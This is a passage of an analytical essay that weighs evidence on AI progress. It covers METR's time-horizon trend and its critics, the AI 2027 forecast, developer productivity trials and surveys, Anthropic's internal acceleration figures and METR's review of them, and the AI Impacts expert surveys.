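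Even within software, the tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score every task and that none involves other agents to coordinate or compete with. He also criticises the small and biased sample of people whose times set the scale, and concludes that readers can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. It describes a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

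Companies' internal data now give some idea of how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are well below what METR's chart would suggest, since it put Opus 4.6 at 50% on 12-hour tasks in February. But progress was still fast. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete 23% of the time at least doubled in seven months.

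The gap looks much larger at 80% success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI reaches this level on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend predicted tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Naam notes that specialists may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would explain much, but not all, of the difference. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is the best evidence so far against using METR's trend to predict real work, though the growth comparison covers only four months and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

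Another dispute is over the shape of the growth. METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown. But as METR notes, the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't show that growth will continue. Kwa also thinks growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks.

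Finally, equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version of this concern on METR's data by estimating how hard each task is for AI and comparing that with how long it takes people. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

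This matters most for models with horizons in that range. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities without converting them to human time, the results were almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. They don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but warn that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the same pattern.

### Growth over years and gaps between recent models

Most of these errors distort a comparison of two recent models much more than they distort the long-run trend. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times in 32 months, or about once every 4.9 months. Progress would still be very fast if Opus 4.5's true horizon were half the estimate (5.5 doublings, one every 5.8 months) or twice the estimate (7.5 doublings, one every 4.3 months).

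GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 came out about two months apart, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice as long. An error of the size just described could account for the whole difference. Lee therefore concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could be real or just a statistical artefact. Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

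ErnestScribbler found the same contrast when accounting for uncertainty in the human times throughout METR's calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated every task's length by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time wouldn't change.

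An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious, because recent models' horizons depend on those tasks and older models' don't. METR has few measurements of how long people take to do them. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time. The fast growth over several years is therefore well established, but the evidence that it has sped up since 2024 is weaker.

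### AI 2027

Errors in the trend carry over into forecasts that extend it. The best-known such forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. One of the models behind it estimated the time horizon an AI would need to match the best programmers at an AI company, and when METR's trend would reach that level. The model also allowed for AI speeding up the research along the way.

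The model gave considerable weight to growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes D months, the total time for all the doublings is:

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 10 × D

If D is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it is at the start. A horizon about 1,000 times as long as today's estimated horizon is ten doublings away, and the curve reaches it in 29 months. If today's true horizon is 1,000 times shorter than the estimate, reaching the same goal takes 20 doublings and 40 months, only about ten months longer. With a constant doubling time, the same error would cause a delay of 45 months.

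In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique whose main point was that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the answer and had little support in the data. The criticism is sound, although Kwa's argument that growth must eventually speed up gives some reason to include such a curve. It is hard to know when the speed-up starts and how strong it is.

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025 that put fully automated coding several years later than the old one had. The new model still depends heavily on how quickly the doublings get easier. Kwa points out in the METR post that changing this setting can move the arrival of the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on what the setting should be. By comparison, an error of a factor of two in today's horizon would move the date by only about four months, at 131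 days per doubling.

In early 2026 the group graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events the scenario placed two years away would take about three. By November, Kokotajlo had come to think less time was left. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed set to happen in 2027 "after all".

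Other assessments from that month disagree about whether AI is ahead of the scenario or behind it. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged this to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looked at the scenario's prediction that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. He calculates that this overstates the length of tasks AI can complete in real work inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100.

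Both assessments could be right. AI might speed up research by doing thousands of short, well-defined tasks while people still decide what to try next, which wouldn't require a model that can work alone on a months-long project. In that case *AI 2027* would have been roughly right about the pace of research but badly wrong about the time horizons it used to predict that pace.

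## How much AI speeds up work: experiments, self-reports and company records

A model that can complete long tasks may still save its users little time if they have to write detailed instructions, then check and fix the results. Researchers have tried to measure the time saved by timing people, asking them how much time they save, and counting what they produce. Their estimates range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain. The tools improved between studies, but the studies also measured different things.

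### The trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Because METR randomised tasks rather than people, every programmer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between programmers couldn't explain the result.

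Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

People cited the trial so widely in large part because of this gap between belief and measurement. METR later wrote that it knew of no other study with both survey answers and experimental results for the same people on the same measure. The trial therefore became the standard reason to doubt anyone who reported feeling faster. For example, when Anthropic published its staff's estimates of their own gains from Claude Opus 4.5, a commenter in a forum thread on wunan's page didn't believe them and cited METR's trial as the reason.

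The slowdown itself is much harder to generalise. The programmers knew their projects well, so they had little to learn about the code from an AI model, and mature projects often have strict standards that the model's output has to meet. Becker and colleagues examined 21 such factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. Someone working on unfamiliar code could have saved time with the same tools.

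The 19% figure is probably too high even for these programmers, since small trials that barely reach significance tend to exaggerate effects. The standard error was about 9 points. A reader who had expected AI to cut the time by 10%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would weight that expectation and the trial result by their precision and arrive at a slowdown of about 14%.

The mismatch between perceived and measured speed may outlast the slowdown, because better tools don't necessarily help people judge how long a task would have taken without them. But the estimate of its size comes from the same 16 people, and nobody has shown that the mismatch stays constant as the tools change.

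### Why the follow-up is weak evidence

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The data came from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

METR (2026) reported that AI made the returning programmers 18% faster, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new programmers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero. Weighting the two groups by precision gives a combined gain of about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% faster to 5% slower.

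The change since the first trial is clearer than the effect itself. The ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82 for the returning programmers. If the two trials' errors are independent, a change this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Some of the change may come from which programmers returned, since six of the original 16 didn't, or from which tasks they submitted.

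METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured, because the trial increasingly missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. This happened in several steps:

- To take part, programmers had to accept doing about half of their tasks without AI. By late 2025 more of them were unwilling to do this, so the trial lost those who expected the most from AI.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Anyone who thought that working without AI would waste their time now had less reason to put up with it.
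- Programmers chose which tasks to submit before chance assigned them. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining times without AI look too short.

One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Leaving out such tasks can make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand, on which AI saves 4%, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. All ten tasks would take 80 hours by hand and about 42 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the programmer submits only the eight five-hour tasks, the trial will find a saving of 4%.

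Adding more programmers wouldn't fix this, because they would hold back the same kinds of task. METR notes that only a minority of programmers and tasks dropped out, which limits the bias, but a minority of tasks can account for most of the benefit, as the example shows.

It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the results. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Some said the quality of their finished work, including how much documentation and testing they added, differed between the two conditions. A programmer who finishes sooner but writes fewer tests may just be leaving work for later.

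METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown. A small measured gain would be expected if AI saved programmers 10% of their time, but also if it saved them 50% and they held back the tasks where it helped most, so the result hardly distinguishes between the two. It is stronger evidence that AI no longer slowed these programmers down by 19%, because the main biases all make AI look less useful than it was.

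A different design could remove some of the bias but would create other problems. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks so that participants couldn't withhold any, but those tasks would be less like their normal work. It could instead assign each person to use AI for all tasks or none. Participants would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people would refuse to take part, and the comparison would be less precise because people differ in speed. METR is also considering short, intensive experiments with higher pay.

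### What people say they gain

Surveys don't require people to work without AI, but they rely on people's own estimates of the speedup, which the first trial found to be poor. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and company founders. The median respondent said AI let them work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

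Workers can truthfully report a large gain in speed and a smaller gain in value. Suppose someone who works 40 hours a week uses AI to complete tasks that would take 120 hours without it. Sixty of those hours are work they would have done anyway. The other 60 are extras, such as an interactive chart of their data, that are worth only a fifth as much per hour. Their speed has tripled, but the value of their work is (60 + 60 × 0.2) / 40 = 1.8 times what it was.

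Some evidence suggests that people do take on such extras. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and 27% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they otherwise wouldn't have done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. Counting all these tasks at the time they would have taken by hand exaggerates the gain, though some may have been valuable, and AI can also make important work possible for the first time.

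The respondents to METR's survey also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period of the first trial. The trial's programmers believed something similar. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they actually took 19% longer, which means working at 0.84 times their normal speed. People whom AI is slowing down can therefore give answers like those in the survey, although the survey respondents did different work and may have been right about 2025.

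One could correct the survey answers using the trial, whose programmers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25/0.84). If the survey respondents did the same in 2026, their threefold gain would be about twofold, and the value of their work would have changed by a factor of 0.9 to 1.3. These figures show how much the survey may overstate the gains, but they are not reliable estimates, because nobody knows whether the factor carries over from 16 programmers in early 2025 to other people with much better tools.

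METR examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the bias their colleagues had found, or AI may help less with the work they do.

The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to complete a long survey about it. Surveys generally find larger gains than experiments do, but METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so progress in AI could explain some of the difference.

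### Anthropic's internal figures

AI companies can see what their staff produce as well as what they report about their work. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude was writing nearly all of the company's code, and in a September post it estimated how much of its research Claude was leading. The table includes both figures and the results of informal polls of Anthropic's staff.

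| Figure from Anthropic | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026 | Who wrote the code | Time that people spent giving instructions and reviewing |
| Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Volume of code | Whether the code was good, concise or needed |
| Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Judgements by Anthropic's own models about who led the work | Whether the work went faster, and whether the models judged correctly |
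| Staff were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model in October 2026 | Opinions about one's own work | The pace of the company as a whole |

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor guide to productivity. If typing code took a fifth of an engineer's week, a model that does all the typing frees at most that fifth, and reviewing its code uses up some of that time. The share also can't rise much further, so it won't reflect most future progress.

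The amount of code is more informative, but estimating research output from it requires strong assumptions. Kwa (2026) tried this using an earlier Anthropic figure, which showed that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

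Suppose, as a simplification, that research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else, such as reading and planning. If the amount of code grows eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of that code is padding, useful code has only quadrupled, and output doubles.

The formula assumes that code can partly replace other work, for instance when a researcher tries ten ideas instead of working out which is best. Commenters on Kwa's post considered the opposite case, in which each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and other work. If coding used to take half of people's time, even instant coding would only double the research they could do and the code they needed for it. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that most of the new code served some other purpose. One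 commenter suggested that teams now test more product ideas in code without finding good ones any more often.

The square-root formula would give a gain of 6.7 times for the newer figure of 45 times. Part of the jump from 8 to 45 may come from the different baselines, since one figure is measured from 2021 to 2024 and the other from 2024 alone. Part may come from AI writing code that people wouldn't have thought worth writing. It becomes less plausible that each line is worth as much as it used to be as the number grows.

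The 26% figure is a closer measure of who is doing the research, but it depends on AI judges. Messing's experiments showed that an absolute score from a single judge can be much less certain than it looks, and that changes in the score are more reliable if the judge stays the same. The rise from under 1% is therefore better evidence than the 26% itself. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Like other trend lines, this one depends on the next tasks being no harder to hand over than the last.

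The productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report in polls have risen quickly. In late 2025, heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times with Claude Opus 4.5, in a survey of fewer than 20 people. With Claude Mythos Preview, the figure was 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI at all if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

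By October 2026 the figure was about 12, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff gave these answers through emoji reactions in Slack, a workplace chat application, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the company's framing of them.

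Even an accurate answer of 12 wouldn't mean the company's models improve 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for training runs. The total time falls to 0.5/12 + 0.5, or 54% of what it was, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data to find out how fast the company's models were improving. Its staff conducted about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and internal analyses. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been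 surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. This score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed the assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

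The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR dated these models by when most employees got access to them. Including them also made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. Data on unreleased models is an advantage over public data, because a company's best internal models can be months ahead of its products.

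When METR included models from every developer in the calculation, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would have exaggerated the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A slow starting period would have a similar effect. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below the company's normal pace, a rate 1.9 times as high would be only about 1.5 times normal.

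METR also had to work out why progress at Anthropic had sped up, but it couldn't compare the company with a version of itself that didn't use AI. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it lasted.

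METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress had doubled, a simple reading is that without AI it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. The estimate is much weaker evidence than the benchmark trend because the 80% is a subjective judgement, METR thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter.

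Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to a note at the top, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

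The redacted evidence still has some value, because METR saw it and reached its own conclusions. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. But readers who rely on the redacted evidence are trusting METR's judgement, and METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

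### The August risk report

METR used the same access to check what Anthropic had already told the public. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less definite in a private version that METR also read. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from this version's figures that one of the company's main indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

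METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

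The dispute is partly about how to report an uncertain estimate that is close to a threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, since METR's own benchmark estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody could say with confidence which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how easily it could be wrong.

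### What the designs jointly support

A 19% slowdown on familiar code in early 2025 is compatible with a doubling of progress at one AI company in late 2026. The tools were more than a year apart. The trial measured hours per task, while the assessment measured how fast test scores were rising, which also depends on computing power, data and good ideas.

The evidence that AI was saving technical workers time by early 2026 is fairly strong. The second trial probably understates the gain and the surveys probably overstate it, but both point to a gain. Agreement between methods with opposite biases is stronger evidence than agreement between several surveys, whose respondents could all be making the same mistake.

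The size of the gain is much less certain. For experienced programmers in early 2026, a reasonable range is from the few per cent found in METR's second trial to somewhere below the threefold gain that people reported. Programmers who refuse to work without AI may well be near the top of that range. These figures are also weak evidence of how much the stronger models of late 2026 speed up work.

A true acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic as a whole fits the evidence, but only for tasks whose results are easy to grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The polls and code counts make it more likely that AI is an important cause of the acceleration, but they don't support a figure of 12 or 45 for the pace of research. They come from the same company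 over the same months, so they are not independent of each other.

A company could learn more by taking AI tools away from some of its staff. METR suggests that future surveys try a version of this by asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, then paying some of them to do it. In METR's own survey, the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, but no respondent had to pay.

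## Surveys of experts: what an average of opinions can show

Experts surveyed about the future of AI have to predict things nobody has seen yet, whereas people who estimate their own productivity can at least compare it with how they used to work. News reports usually reduce thousands of survey answers to one year or one percentage. The longest-running of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

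### From a question to a published year

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses (15%). They published their analysis plan in advance, which makes selective reporting harder.

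Most questions went to a random subset of respondents. One group of 1,714 people estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A group of 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability. Half saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the number of years. The other half saw fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and filled in the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three points to show how that person's probability rises over time, using the *gamma distribution*, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. For the question about every task, the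 average probability reached 50% in 2047, the date most reports quote.

The 2047 forecast comes from averaging researchers' probabilities, so it isn't the answer of the researcher in the middle, although people often call it the median forecast. If three people put the probability of an event by some year at 2%, 10% and 90%, the average is 34%, even though two of the three think the event is very unlikely by then.

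### How the calculation moves the date

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the same answers to see how much these choices matter. The combined result barely changed when he replaced the original curves with ones that matched all three points exactly. The original curves had only two adjustable numbers, so they usually couldn't pass through all three points. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

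How the curves are combined matters more. In the example above, the median of the three probabilities is 10%, while the average is 34%. If the same three people say 20%, 95% and 100% for a later year, the median is 95% and the average is 72%. The median therefore starts lower and ends higher, which makes the group look more certain. Adamczewski preferred the median, mainly for convenience, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

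Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight. The table shows when each version of the analysis reaches a given probability. (The original paper's 50% date for occupations was 2116, slightly later than in this recalculation.)

| Answers used | How the curves are combined | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
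| Every occupation | Average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, pooled | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling explains nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073, since the change of method alone hardly affected the 50% date for either question. The method's effect is visible in the last column, where the pooled answers reach 80% in 2103, earlier than either set of answers does when averaged.

Reporting a single date also leaves out how much researchers disagree. For 2048, the middle half of the pooled answers ran from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. The much narrower 95% confidence band in charts of the original results shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski therefore recommends reporting two dates, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

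### The same question in different words

A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. In 2023, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the combined forecast of how long it would take until machines could do every task, from 17 years to 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, and a different weighting would have changed the headline forecast.

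The effect also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. The typical respondent who filled in years put the 50% point 20 years away, while the typical one who filled in probabilities gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a bigger difference, moving the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. This is strange, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap but suggested possible causes. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and name a job that machines would take over last. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major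 disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

Writers who cite the survey can choose between these two very different dates. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited it. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the one for tasks and one gave both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports both but says that the occupations estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues had told respondents to ignore deployment, and they suspected that some respondents had made the same mistake.

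The questions about extinction show a framing effect too. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their average answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. Another group estimated the probability of this happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. That is just one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher, yet the average was 19.4% and the median was 10%. The averages differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and there was a similar difference in the 2022 survey.

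Larger samples don't remove framing effects, because everyone who gets a particular version of a question reads the same wording. With a million respondents, AI Impacts would know almost exactly how researchers answer each version, but the answers would still differ between versions. The gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, even though the 2024 survey had far fewer respondents than the one before. Respondents also share sources of information, and averaging doesn't remove the errors this causes.

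Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question at least shows readers how large the framing effect is. A survey that asks each question in only one way may have framing effects just as large, but its readers can't tell.

### Who answers

A commenter on a summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. This could matter a lot when 85% of invitees don't respond. Suppose half of the respondents see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond, only a third of all invitees would hold it.

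Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Few people left when they reached those questions, since 95% of those who answered anything got to the end. Grace also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as the whole group.

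Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected less extreme outcomes. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they expected human-level AI sooner and saw more risk. Correcting for this second group's lower response rate would make the results more alarming.

This is a good answer to the claim that worried activists produced the 5% median, but a weaker answer to the concern that people who responded differ in other ways from those who didn't. Someone who has barely thought about extinction may answer a survey on the future of AI because they find recent progress impressive, while a colleague who is bored by the subject deletes the invitation. The $50 payment probably helped by giving both of them a reason to respond, but nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond would have said.

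Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the 2024 survey, notes that leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite. The survey therefore probably includes too few of the researchers who see the strongest models first, and a higher response rate would not fix this.

### The 2024 survey and the mathematics question

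AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, got 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date for every task moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for every occupation moved from 2116 to 2098.

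The median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power rose from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their answers. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, which is barely enough to put the median at 10%.

Most of the survey's long-range forecasts will take decades to check, but one can already be tested. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports a median estimate of about 2054.

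It happened within two years. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In July, AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Todd adds that in September AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. He writes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

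A 50% date of 2054 still leaves some chance of success in the 2020s, so a single early solution could have surprised even good forecasters. Hundreds are harder to reconcile with good forecasting. They come from a few closely related models, so they don't count as hundreds of separate forecasting errors, but they do show that the researchers badly misjudged how close AI was to this ability.

The survey's own forecasts were inconsistent, which was a warning sign. A machine able to do every task could also solve open problems in mathematics, so the date for every task should not be earlier than the date for mathematics. Yet the respondents' date for every task was 2042, 12 years before their date for mathematics alone. In 2023 the dates had been 2047 and about 2050 respectively. Only about 250 people answered each question about a single task in that survey, so chance may explain some of the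 change between surveys.

A much smaller group, 14 people on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), came closer. Their median date for AI solving a Millennium problem on its own was December 2033, and they gave it a 39% chance of happening before 2030. Their question was stricter in one way, since it also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. One question is not enough to show that such forecasters are better in general.

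### When a vote share becomes a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, runs a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asks the same experts new questions at regular intervals, and also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Many questions concern a measurable quantity on a fixed date, so the institute can grade the answers later.

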